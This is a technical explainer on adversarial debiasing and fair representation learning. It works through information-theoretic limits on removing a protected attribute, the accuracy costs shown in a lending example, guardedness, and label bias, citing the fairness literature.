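# Why forcing a representation to carry no information about a label can destroy it: independence and usefulness in adversarial debiasing

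## What adversarial debiasing asks of a representation

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine learning model so that its internal features reveal as little as possible about a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race. It uses two models. The first makes the prediction its developers want, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. The second, called the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the first model's features, and training adjusts those features until the adversary predicts poorly. The method comes from research on algorithmic fairness, which studies how models trained on past decisions repeat the discrimination in those decisions.

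Deleting a protected attribute from the data may not stop a model from inferring it, which is a reason to try removing it from the representation instead. For example, a company training a model to screen résumés might delete the column that records each applicant's sex. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) tested a much more thorough deletion, which also removed names, gendered words and hobbies. A simple model that used only word frequencies could still distinguish men's résumés from women's with an AUC of 0.75, and BigBird, a neural language model for long documents, reached 0.82. AUC is the chance that a classifier puts a random pair, one man's résumé and one woman's, in the right order, so random guessing scores 0.5. The models could still do this because of what Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call redundant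 encodings, which are other features that can be used to predict the protected one.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, tested adversarial debiasing on a small artificial example. The protected attribute r is 0 or 1, and a hidden quantity v equals r plus noise. The model receives r and a noisy measurement u of v, and predicts whether a second noisy measurement of v is positive. Ordinary training gave u and r roughly equal positive weights. Deleting r would not have made the predictions independent of it, because u is on average one unit higher when r is 1. After adversarial training, the model still needed r, but with a negative weight that subtracted its influence from u. In effect, the model used u − r, which has the same distribution in both groups.

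X is the input, here the résumé, A is the protected attribute, and Y is the target label, such as whether the applicant is qualified. An encoder turns X into a representation Z, the list of features that a predictor uses to predict Y. Taken literally, the goal of adversarial debiasing is for Z to contain no information about A.

### Measuring what the features reveal

Information theory makes "no information" exact. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A before anyone has looked at the features, and the conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

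$$H(A)=-\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a),\qquad I(Z;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid Z).$$

Suppose an encoder reduces each applicant's résumé to a single bit, Z, which is 1 if the résumé mentions a team sport and 0 if it doesn't. There are 100 applicants, 50 women and 50 men, and Z is 1 for 40 of the men and 10 of the women. Before seeing Z, both sexes are equally likely, so H(A) is 1 bit. Among those with Z = 1, 80% are men, and among those with Z = 0, 80% are women. An 80/20 split has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so the mutual information I(Z;A) is about 0.28 bits. If 25 résumés in each group mentioned a team sport, Z would not help predict sex, and I(Z;A) would be zero. In general, the mutual information is zero exactly when Z and A are independent, meaning that Z has the same distribution in every group.

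### The training game

Call the encoder f, the predictor g and the adversary h. The objective is then

$$\min_{f,g}\;\max_{h}\;\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(f(X)),A)\big].$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The adversary maximises the expression, and because the second term has a minus sign, it does this by making its own loss on A small. The encoder minimises the expression, so it makes the loss on Y small and the adversary's loss large. The predictor affects only the first term, so it just learns to predict Y.

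In one round of training, a batch of résumés passes through the encoder, and the predictor and adversary each output probabilities. The adversary's weights then take a small step that lowers its loss. Next, the encoder and predictor take their own step with the adversary held fixed. Edwards and Storkey (2015) used this strict alternation by default in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, and they acknowledge that it is a heuristic with no formal guarantee of convergence.

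Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, found a neat way to fold the alternation into ordinary training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which record how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and which training software computes backwards from the output to the input. Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass the layer leaves the features as they are. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −1. The adversary therefore learns normally, while the encoder's weights θ receive the adversary's gradient with its sign flipped:

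$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

where μ is the step size and the two L's are the losses on Y and on A. Without the flip the two gradients would add up, and the encoder would learn features that reveal A *better*. An earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), puts the weight inside the layer, which then multiplies by −λ.

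Researchers were learning fair representations before they used adversaries to do it. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, assigned each person at random to one of several prototypes, with probabilities that depended on the person's features, and penalised any difference between the groups in how often they were assigned to each prototype. Two further terms rewarded reconstructing X faithfully and predicting Y accurately. Ganin and colleagues used an adversary for domain adaptation rather than fairness, so their "attribute" was whether an example came from the training data or from a new domain, such as reviews of a different kind of product. Inspired by that work, Edwards and Storkey replaced the direct comparison of groups with a neural adversary and tested it on census data with sex as the attribute and on hospital data with race. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues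 moved the adversary to the output, where it receives only the prediction. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, argued for keeping it on Z, because an adversary with access to all the features is strictly more powerful and its failure is evidence about every later use of them.

### Why the adversary's loss measures information

Hold the encoder fixed and let the adversary output a probability r(a|z) for each group a when it receives the features z. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

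$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log r(A\mid Z)\big]=H(A\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,r(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones, p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. So the lowest loss any adversary can reach is H(A|Z). In the sports example, the ideal adversary assigns a probability of 80% to either male or female, depending on Z, and has a loss of 0.72 bits.

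The encoder is trained to raise that lowest loss, H(A|Z). Seeing Z can't increase the average uncertainty about A, so H(A|Z) never exceeds H(A), and the two are equal exactly when I(Z;A) = 0. The features are therefore independent of the attribute if even the ideal adversary has a loss of H(A), which is the loss from ignoring the features and always predicting the group proportions. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) derives the adversarial objective from mutual information in this way, and Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for an adversary that receives only the prediction.

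The same identity shows what the weight λ does. With an ideal predictor and an ideal adversary, and leaving out constants, the encoder minimises

$$\lambda\,I(Z;A)-I(Z;Y).$$

A constant representation scores zero, so any other representation is better only if I(Z;Y) is greater than λ times I(Z;A). The sports bit carries 0.28 bits about sex. If it carried 0.10 bits about who is qualified, the encoder would score higher by outputting the same value for everybody whenever λ was above about 0.36. At a finite λ, the best representation may still carry a little information about A. The penalty becomes a strict requirement of independence only as λ grows without limit. Moyer and colleagues, who relax that requirement to a penalty, call independence "a very strong condition".

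This assumes an ideal adversary, and real ones fall short. If an adversary predicts 60/40 in the sports example where the truth is 80/20, its loss is 0.85 bits, which suggests that Z holds 0.15 bits about sex when it really holds 0.28. The error is always an underestimate. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus, 2018) states that H(A) minus the adversary's loss is a *lower* bound on the mutual information. Guaranteeing that the information is gone requires an upper bound, which Moyer and colleagues point out the adversary does not supply.

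Moyer and colleagues suggest training the adversary harder, and Madras and colleagues also want it to be as strong as possible. But Edwards and Storkey found that when the adversary is too competent, the encoder receives weak gradients and stops learning. They tried freezing the adversary whenever its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, with mixed results. The adversary that the theory requires may therefore be too strong for the encoder to learn from. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if training converges, the adversary gains nothing from the prediction. However, their proof needs a loss that is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, and they concede that most neural networks don't satisfy this.

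### What independence buys

The attraction of an independent representation is that it settles the matter for everyone downstream. Demographic parity is the requirement that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1),$$

where Ŷ is the prediction. If Z has the same distribution among men and women, then so does anything computed from Z alone, and every predictor built on it satisfies demographic parity whether or not its builder cares. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, prove this from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no processing of Z can add information about A.

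Madras and colleagues consider a data owner who sells representations to a vendor. The vendor may be indifferent to fairness or may want to discriminate, and the owner can't inspect what the vendor builds. Independence protects against both kinds of vendor. They also show that approximate independence still limits discrimination. The gap in positive rates of any predictor on Z is at most the score of the best possible adversary, when that score is the largest difference between the groups that any yes-or-no test on Z can find. In the sports example, Z is 1 for 80% of men and 20% of women, so no rule based on Z can favour one sex by more than 60 percentage points, and the rule "interview everyone with a sport" reaches that limit.

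Whether demographic parity is the right goal is a separate dispute. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, object that a company could satisfy it by picking equal shares of the men and the women, but choosing qualified men and unqualified women. They also object that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever Y is correlated with A. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, a model that picks exactly the qualified applicants violates parity because it picks men and women at different rates.

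Their alternative, equalized odds, asks for the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. The corresponding requirement on the features is class-conditional independence, which means that among people with the same Y, Z has the same distribution in every group. Requiring Z to be independent of A without conditioning on Y is called marginal independence. To train for the conditional version, one gives the adversary the true label Y along with its usual input, so that it is rewarded only for what Z reveals about A beyond what Y does. If the encoder succeeds completely, the adversary's loss is H(A|Y) instead of H(A). The conditional version is less general. As Kairouz and colleagues remark, a guarantee of equalized odds holds only for the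 particular Y that the developers had in mind, whereas marginal independence gives demographic parity even on tasks nobody has thought of yet.

### Guardedness, or independence from a limited adversary

Independence defeats every conceivable adversary. A good deal of practical work settles for less, especially work on concept erasure, which edits existing representations to remove one attribute and keep the rest. The term there is guardedness. *Null It Out* (2020) counts an attribute as guarded against a class of classifiers if none of them predicts it from the features better than by always guessing the majority group. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, restate the idea in bits. For a family V of permitted predictors they use

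$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to A)=H_{\mathcal V}(A)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Z),$$

where the last term is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family reaches with the features, and the term before it is the lowest without them. Guardedness means that this difference is close to zero. If the family contains every possible predictor, the quantity is ordinary mutual information, and full nonlinear guardedness is the same thing as independence.

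Linear guardedness, where the family contains only linear models, is far weaker. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear concept erasure, proves that it holds exactly when the average feature vector is the same in every group. A nonlinear model may still be able to tell such groups apart. Suppose Z has two features, each +1 or −1, with the four combinations equally common, and the signs match for men and differ for women. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear model can lower its cross-entropy by using the features, but their product gives the sex of every applicant.

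Even linear scores reveal sex here once somebody applies a cutoff. The sum of the two features averages 0 in both groups, but it exceeds 1 for half of the men and none of the women. *LEACE* lists statistical parity of every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to linear guardedness, but parity there must mean equal average scores, not equal rates of acceptance. Predicting sex from the cutoff is 75% accurate, so these features would pass the test of *LEACE* but fail the accuracy-based test of *Null It Out*.

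More worryingly, Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar four-cornered arrangement to show that a later classifier with four classes, one for each corner, can have only linear boundaries and still predict labels that completely reveal the attribute. The data-processing inequality would rule this out for true mutual information, but it does not hold in general when information is measured with a restricted family of models. They also prove that a two-class classifier can't leak the attribute in this way, provided the guarding holds against models that themselves predict by applying a cutoff.

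### Collapse, ceilings and apparent removal

When the adversary's loss reaches H(A), at least three quite different things may have happened, and people often confuse them.

The representation may have collapsed. Edwards and Storkey note that the adversarial term on its own has a trivial solution, a constant Z, and Kairouz and colleagues note that pure noise is another. Both are independent of A, but they also carry no information about X, so I(Z;X) is zero and no predictor on Z does better than always predicting the more common label.

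Or the representation may be truly independent of A and still useful, but only up to a limit set by the data, which no encoder can exceed. The usual reason is unequal base rates. If a larger share of men than of women is qualified, knowing Y fully would reveal something about sex, so an independent Z can't fully determine Y. In one experiment, *Degendering Resumes* obfuscated gender perfectly, but the resulting screening model was useless. That result alone doesn't show whether the limit was low because résumés contain so little that is both relevant and independent of gender, or whether the editing removed relevant material that a better method would have kept.

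Finally, the adversary may be at chance only because it is too weak or has fallen behind, while the information is still in Z. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may uncover what a weak one missed. One way to check is to freeze the encoder, train a new classifier on Z and measure how well it recovers A. Moyer and colleagues ran a comparison of this sort on census data. A classifier recovered sex with 88.8% accuracy from the features of an earlier adversarial method, and with 77.6% accuracy from those of their own method, which has no adversary. Both figures are well above the 67.5% achieved by always guessing the more common sex. Accuracy on Y was 83.1% for the adversarial features and 84.2% for theirs. Good accuracy on Y is therefore weak evidence that debiasing has worked, and accuracy higher than any features independent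 of A could achieve on the data proves that Z still contains information about A.

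## Lending with unequal repayment rates: the accuracy that independence costs

Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size. In group 0, 20% of borrowers repay, and in group 1, 60% do. A is the group, and Y is 1 for a borrower who repays. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes an arrangement in which a credit bureau turns each applicant's record X into a representation Z, the bank receives only Z, and a government regulator oversees how fairly the bank can use it. To isolate the effect of independence on accuracy, assume at first that X determines both who will repay and who belongs to which group. A bank with access to X could then predict every applicant's repayment correctly. If Z has to be independent of A, a bank that sees only Z can be right about at most 80% of applicants.

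### Why equal acceptance rates force mistakes

Independence guarantees demographic parity, so the bank accepts the same share of both groups. Call that share r, and take 100 applicants from each group. Only 20 people in group 0 will repay, so if the bank accepts 50 of them, at least 30 of those loans are mistakes. If it accepts 10, it turns away at least 10 people who would have repaid. The error rate in a group is therefore at least the distance between r and the group's base rate:

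$$\mathrm{Err}_0\ge|r-0.2|,\qquad \mathrm{Err}_1\ge|0.6-r|,\qquad \mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge 0.4.$$

The last inequality holds because the distances from r to 0.2 and from r to 0.6 can't add up to less than the distance between 0.2 and 0.6. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the same result for any two base rates and for every encoder and predictor. They also show that under approximate parity, where the two acceptance rates differ by some amount, the errors must sum to at least the base-rate gap minus that amount.

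With perfect data, the bank can reach the bound at any acceptance rate from 20% to 60%:

| Share accepted | Accepted in group 0 | Accepted in group 1 | Err₀ + Err₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all 20 repayers | 20 of the 60 repayers | 0 + 0.4 |
| 40% | all 20 repayers, 20 defaulters | 40 of the 60 repayers | 0.2 + 0.2 |
| 60% | all 20 repayers, 40 defaulters | all 60 repayers | 0.4 + 0 |

Each of these policies classifies 80% of applicants correctly. Rejecting everybody also satisfies parity, but classifies only 60% correctly. Requiring independence therefore loses half the accuracy that perfect data would have added over blind guessing. The bound treats wrongly rejecting a good customer and making a bad loan as equally bad, but the bank would still have a preference among the three rows, since the first turns away 40 good customers and the last makes 40 bad loans.

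All three policies also treat similar people differently. At 20%, every repayer in group 0 gets a loan, while a repayer in group 1 has one chance in three. At 60%, repayers do equally well in both groups, but half of the defaulters in group 0 get loans and none of those in group 1 do. No cleverer policy avoids this. Suppose the bank accepts repayers with probability p and defaulters with probability q, whichever group they are in. Parity then requires

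$$0.2p+0.8q=0.6p+0.4q,$$

which holds only if p = q, and in that case the bank's decisions have nothing to do with repayment. The same algebra, applied to each value of Z in turn, shows that a representation with both marginal and class-conditional independence has I(Z;Y) = 0 whenever the base rates differ. A bureau that wants useful features has to choose between the two.

McNamara and colleagues describe this as a tension between group fairness (equal outcomes across groups) and individual fairness (similar treatment of similar people). In their experiments on census and criminal-justice data, a heavier penalty for revealing the group made it possible to guarantee smaller differences between groups. It also substantially distorted more individuals' records, which weakened the guarantee that similar people would receive similar decisions.

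The bound weights both groups equally regardless of their size, which matters when one is small. If group 0 made up only 10% of applicants, the bank could accept 60% of each group and be right about 96% of people overall, but every mistake would be in group 0. Overall accuracy would then almost completely obscure that group's high error rate. Zhao and Gordon point out that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap, so 20% or more here.

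With noisy data, a model's errors may exceed the bound even without debiasing. In Zhao and Gordon's census data, the base rates differ by about 0.20, but an ordinary network's errors already summed to 0.275. Adversarial training at its heaviest setting raised the sum to 0.360, an increase that the base-rate gap alone did not force.

### The ceiling in bits

Information theory gives a second limit, which applies to the representation itself. The information that Z carries about A and Y together can be split in two ways, depending on which of them comes first:

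$$I(Z;A)+I(Z;Y\mid A)=I(Z;Y)+I(Z;A\mid Y).$$

If Z is independent of A, the first term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so

$$I(Z;Y)\le I(Z;Y\mid A)\le H(Y\mid A).$$

If Z is independent of the group, it can resolve at most as much uncertainty about repayment as remains once the group is known. Across both groups 40% of borrowers repay, so H(Y) is about 0.97 bits. Within the groups the uncertainty is 0.72 and 0.97 bits, and the average, H(Y|A), is about 0.85 bits. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) proves a version that also covers incomplete removal: I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

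A ceiling of 0.85 out of 0.97 bits suggests a much milder loss than the fall from 100% to 80% accuracy. The ceiling is in fact too generous. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate the exact optimum for a binary Y and A when X determines both:

$$\max_{Z:\,I(Z;A)=0} I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-\Delta\cdot H(A),$$

where Δ is the difference between the base rates. For the bank this is 0.97 − 0.4 × 1, or about 0.57 bits.

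A credit bureau could reach this optimum with three grades. It gives a high grade to 20 repayers in each group and a low grade to 40 defaulters in each group. The remaining 40 people in each group, all defaulters in group 0 and all repayers in group 1, get the middle grade. Every grade is equally common in the two groups, so the grade carries no information about A. Everyone with a high grade repays and everyone with a low grade defaults, but the 40% of applicants with the middle grade are equally likely to do either, which is one bit of uncertainty for each of them. No other representation independent of A does better, because group 0 has only 20 repayers to match with the 60 in group 1, and the other 40 repayers in group 1 have to share their grades with defaulters.

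The difference between 0.85 and 0.57 bits is I(Z;A|Y), the information the grade carries about the group once the outcome is known. A borrower with a middle grade must be in group 0 if they default and in group 1 if they repay. So anyone who sees the grades and later learns who repaid can tell with certainty which group 40% of the borrowers belong to, even though the grades alone carry no information about the group.

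Removing the last traces of dependence causes a surprisingly large loss of accuracy. Suppose the regulator tolerates 0.01 bits of information about the group. By a theorem of McNamara and colleagues, the acceptance rates can then differ by at most about 12 percentage points. The bank could accept 44% of group 0 and 56% of group 1, making 24 mistakes per 100 applicants in group 0 and 4 per 100 in group 1. It would then be right about 86% of applicants instead of 80%, so this small leak recovers almost a third of the lost accuracy. Perfect accuracy requires a larger leak. Zhao and colleagues prove that a representation that keeps all the information about Y must carry at least I(A;Y) about the attribute, which is about 0.125 bits here.

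These two extremes also provide a test for features that fall somewhere between them. Zhao and colleagues show that if

$$\frac{I(Z;A)}{I(A;Y)}+\frac{H(Y\mid Z)}{\Delta\cdot H(A)}>1,$$

then some other representation reveals no more about the group and more about repayment. For example, features that leak 0.05 bits about the group and leave 0.30 bits of uncertainty about repayment score about 0.40 + 0.75, so the bureau could do better. The reason is that it can always mix the two extremes at random, using the three grades for some applicants and reporting Y itself for the rest.

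### When the attribute is irrelevant, and when it is the target

If both groups repaid at the same rate, Δ would be zero and independence would not reduce accuracy, because the bureau could send Y. This assumes that the encoder can compute Y from its inputs. If the inputs contain too little information, the encoder may have to collapse even when A and Y are independent.

At the other extreme, everybody in group 1 repays and nobody in group 0 does. Then A = Y and H(Y|A) = 0, so any Z independent of A has I(Z;Y) = 0. The bank's error rates in the two groups sum to at least 1, and if the groups are the same size, it is right half the time. The same thing happens if developers try to hide the target label itself, for example by training features to predict sex while using an adversary to remove information about sex.

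With ideal models, the encoder minimises λI(Z;A) − I(Z;Y), which becomes (λ − 1)I(Z;Y) when A = Y. If λ is below 1, the best encoder keeps all the information about Y, as it would without an adversary. If λ is above 1, it removes all of that information. Z still need not be constant, because it can carry information about parts of X unrelated to repayment.

### How strong a link removal methods can tolerate

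Li and colleagues tested how existing methods behave as A comes closer to determining Y. In their first experiment, networks learned to read handwritten digits, and each digit had its own colour in the training images. The test images had random colours, so a network that relied on colour would do badly. Lowering the variance of the training colours strengthened the link between colour and digit, and at zero variance the colour determined the digit.

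Earlier papers had tested only variances from 0.02 to 0.05, where the methods worked well. Li and colleagues tested variances down to zero, training 15 times at each setting, and found each method's breaking point, the largest variance at which it no longer did better than an ordinary classifier. The breaking point was 0.012 for EnD, 0.007 for BackMI and 0.002 for CSAD. At zero, every method performed close to chance. So methods that perform similarly on the usual test may tolerate quite different amounts of bias.

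The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the target and sex as the attribute. Li and colleagues removed every blond man and every non-blond woman from the training set. On a balanced test set, an ordinary network was right 66.1% of the time, and six removal methods scored between 63.2% and 66.8%. The methods also removed almost no information about sex. When the measurements are converted to bits, the ordinary network's features carried about 0.82 bits, and the six methods' features carried between 0.79 and 0.82. On census data with the same kind of training set, the features of all six methods still carried one bit about sex, the maximum possible.

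As the A = Y case shows, no method could have both removed the attribute and kept its accuracy on such training data. But the theory doesn't determine whether a method will lose accuracy or fail to remove the attribute. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods kept accuracy because their objectives put more weight on it, which fits the calculation with λ above.

The result is also hard to interpret because hair colour can itself reveal sex. If all the women in a training set are blond and none of the men are, a network that looks only at hair will have features that reveal sex perfectly on that set, and it will still do very well on the balanced test. In this extreme case, measuring I(Z;A) on the training data can't distinguish that network from one that wrongly relies on the rest of the face.

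Li and colleagues also built 16 training sets between the original photographs and the extreme version by varying the number of exceptions, such as blond men. With very few exceptions, the methods left the information about sex in place. Once the number of exceptions passed the breaking point, the methods began to remove that information, and with more exceptions they could improve accuracy and removal at the same time.

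They measure the strength of the link by H(Y|A), where lower values mean more bias, but this measure can mislead. H(Y|A) is only about 0.52 bits in the original photographs, against 0.85 for the bank, mostly because few people are blond. By mutual information, the link between blond hair and sex is weaker than the one between repayment and group, at about 0.08 bits given the shares of blond men and women that Li and colleagues report (2% and 24%).

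### When every other attribute is sensitive

So far the bureau has had one attribute to hide. Some researchers hoped for features that reveal the target label and nothing else. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) examines this hope. The name comes from the computer security rule that a program should have only the privileges it needs.

The repayment label itself carries information about a borrower's group, which is called fundamental leakage. Someone who knows only whether each borrower repaid can guess group 1 for repayers and group 0 for defaulters, and will be correct for 70% of people instead of 50%. Any features that let the bank predict repayment perfectly also allow this guess. The three grades prevent it only because they leave repayment uncertain for people in the middle grade.

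Least-privilege learning allows this leakage but requires that Z reveal nothing *more* about any attribute than Y does. If X determines Y, the bureau can meet this requirement by sending only Y. Real labels are usually less certain. Stadler and colleagues prove that if every label has some chance of occurring for every input, the requirement conflicts with usefulness. If Z multiplies the accuracy of guessing Y by some factor, there is an attribute for which Z improves an adversary's guesses by at least the same factor, even if the adversary already knows Y. In that case, perfect least privilege is possible only if Z collapses, meaning that it is independent of X.

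A borrower with an excellent record may default because of an accident. Someone who knows about the default still learns from the bank's features that this borrower looked reliable on paper. Features that predict an uncertain outcome have to contain information about the person that the outcome doesn't reveal.

The theorem lets the adversary choose the attribute after seeing how the features work, and some of these attributes may be harmless, so it doesn't show that useful features must leak race or sex in particular. Stadler and colleagues tested 12 attributes of face photographs, such as smiling, perceived sex and pale skin, making each the target in turn. For every target, the features leaked at least one other attribute, beyond what the label revealed, by more than their usefulness for the target. The researchers then used gradient reversal to censor whichever attribute had leaked most.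 Its leakage fell, but in every case they found another attribute that leaked by more than the features' usefulness.

### If the repayment records are wrong

All of these results measure utility against the recorded Y. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan objected that researchers often blame biased labels for unfairness and then use the same labels to measure how much fairness reduces accuracy. If the labels are wrong, some of the measured loss may come from counting correct predictions as errors.

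The bank example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 60% of people in both groups really repay, but a collection agency wrongly records two thirds of group 0's repayers, chosen at random, as defaulters. The records again show repayment rates of 20% and 60%. The bank can tell from X who will really repay and which group they are in, but not whose record will be wrong. If it maximises accuracy on the records, it rejects everybody in group 0, since even a person there who will repay has only a one in three chance of a good record. Its decisions match 90% of the records but are right for only 70% of the people. Under demographic parity, the most accurate policy on the same records is to accept the 60% in each group who will repay. Those decisions match only 80% of the records but are right for everybody.

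However, the same data could also arise if the records are correct. People in group 0 who look reliable may default two times out of three because they have less savings to fall back on. Then the parity policy makes 40 bad loans in group 0, and the lost accuracy is real. No calculation on X, A and the recorded Y can distinguish these two cases, so doing so requires outside knowledge of how the records were produced.

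When the records are biased, parity can also make the bank reject more people who would have repaid. If X reveals what the agency will record, the bank can satisfy parity by accepting only the 20 recorded repayers in group 0 and 20 of the 60 in group 1. It then rejects 40 people in each group who would have repaid. A bank that simply followed the records would have rejected only the 40 in group 0.

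Wick and colleagues tested their objection on simulated data, including a version of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida. They made the true labels independent of the protected attribute and then added bias. Fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels and more accurate on the true ones. The simulation assumes that the groups are really equal, which is the main point in dispute. Wick and colleagues say their conclusions may not apply where the groups differ. They also note that a fairer classifier isn't automatically more accurate, since a completely random one is fair too. The NeurIPS 2019 organisers accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers found its experimental validation lacking.

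Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) support the objection with a proof in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They prove that ideal distributions always exist on which the best accuracy and fairness can be achieved together, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the biased data. But the proof doesn't show that these distributions describe the actual borrowers.

The remedy also depends on the kind of bias. Recorded outcomes can be wrong (label bias), or they can come from an unrepresentative sample (selection bias), as when a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. In simulations by Wick and colleagues, most fairness methods worked under label bias but failed under selection bias. The exception was their own method, which also penalised group differences on unlabelled data. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these results and finds that reweighing,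 which gives some training examples more influence than others, corrects selection bias but not label bias.

Evidence from real data is scarce because it requires two sets of labels for the same people. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 pupils that has both the pupils' actual school results and other people's predictions of them. They trained models on the predictions, which they assumed to be more biased. Fairer models agreed less with the predictions but were more accurate on the actual results, and the methods that looked best by the usual comparison did worse on the actual results. Wick and colleagues expected this pattern, but this evidence comes from a single small dataset whose better labels probably still contain some bias.

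## Three-valued data: when only a constant is independent of the attribute

So far, the credit bureau's records have been detailed enough to show each borrower's group, so the bureau could match borrowers across the two groups and give them the same grade. Now suppose the bureau sees only a single field with two or three possible values, and not the group. It may then have to give every borrower the same grade, because any grade that carries information about the field also carries information about the group.

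### The rank condition

An encoder, which may be randomised, is a table of probabilities P(z|x), the chance that it outputs z for an applicant with record x. Since it sees only x, the share of group a that receives z is

$$P(z\mid a)=\sum_x P(z\mid x)\,P(x\mid a).$$

Z is independent of A if every z has the same share in every group. For any two groups a and a′, this means

$$\sum_x P(z\mid x)\,\big[P(x\mid a)-P(x\mid a')\big]=0.$$

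Geometrically, the vector of probabilities P(z|x), with one entry for each value of X, must be orthogonal to the difference between the two groups' distributions. A constant vector always satisfies this condition, because both distributions sum to 1 and their difference therefore sums to 0.

We can check whether any other list passes by putting the distributions into a matrix M, with a row for each group and a column for each value of X. A list w passes if every entry of Mw is the same number c. Each row of M sums to 1, so subtracting c from every entry of w gives a list v with Mv = 0, and v is nonzero if w wasn't constant. Conversely, if Mv = 0 for some nonzero v, then v passes with c = 0, and it can't be constant, because multiplying a constant list by M leaves the constant unchanged. We can then shift and rescale v until its entries lie between 0 and 1 and use them as the probabilities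 that a one-bit code outputs 1.

A non-constant code therefore exists exactly when M sends some nonzero list to zero, which happens exactly when the rank of M is less than the number of values of X. The rank is the number of rows left after discarding, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the others, so it can't exceed the number of groups. If X has more values than there are groups, an encoder that can randomise never has to produce a constant code.

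### Two values, then three

Suppose the bureau sees only Y, whether each borrower repaid, and the base rates are 20% and 60%, as before. Because it can't see the group, it has to treat all repayers alike and all defaulters alike. By the same algebra as for the bank's lending decisions, its output can then be independent of the group only if it ignores repayment. This holds for any gap in base rates, however small. The bureau that could also see the groups kept 0.57 bits about repayment, but this one can't keep any.

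Suppose the bureau sees whether an applicant's savings are low, middle or high. At the bank's city branch, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20% in group 0, and 20%, 30% and 50% in group 1. The difference between the groups is (0.3, 0, −0.3), so a code is independent of the group if it treats low and high savers alike. One such code reports whether the applicant is in the middle band, which is true of 30% of each group. If the groups are the same size, this code keeps 0.88 of the 1.58 bits in the savings band.

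This code avoids collapse, but it may still be useless to the bank. Suppose 30% of low savers repay, 60% of middle savers and 90% of high savers. People outside the middle band are half low savers and half high savers, so 60% of them repay, the same as in the middle band. The code therefore carries 0.88 bits about X but none about Y.

At the rural branch, group 0 again has shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, but group 1 has 20%, 40% and 40%. The difference is now (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). A deterministic code always gives the same output for the same band, so it can only sort the bands into sets. Only the empty set and the full set have the same total share in both groups, so every deterministic code that is independent of the group is constant.

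A randomised code survives. Let it output 1 for every middle saver, for a third of low savers chosen at random, and for no high savers:

$$P(Z=1\mid x)=\left(\tfrac13,\,1,\,0\right).$$

The share receiving a 1 is 0.5/3 + 0.3 in group 0 and 0.2/3 + 0.4 in group 1. Both equal 7/15, or about 47%. If the groups are the same size, this code keeps about 0.68 of the data's 1.58 bits.

No code that reveals nothing about the group does better than the randomised code. To reveal nothing, each output must go to a mix of people who are half from group 0 and half from group 1. At the rural branch, 5/7 of low savers, 3/7 of middle savers and 1/3 of high savers are in group 0. A mix of one low saver to three middle savers is therefore balanced, as is a mix of seven low savers to nine high savers. Any other balanced mix is a blend of these two. Blending only adds uncertainty about the savings band, so the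 best code sorts everybody into these two mixes, as the randomised code does.

This matters for adversarial debiasing because a standard neural network always produces the same features for the same input. At the rural branch, such a network could hide the attribute from a perfect adversary only by mapping all three bands to the same point. Adding a random number to its input would let it keep 0.68 bits of information.

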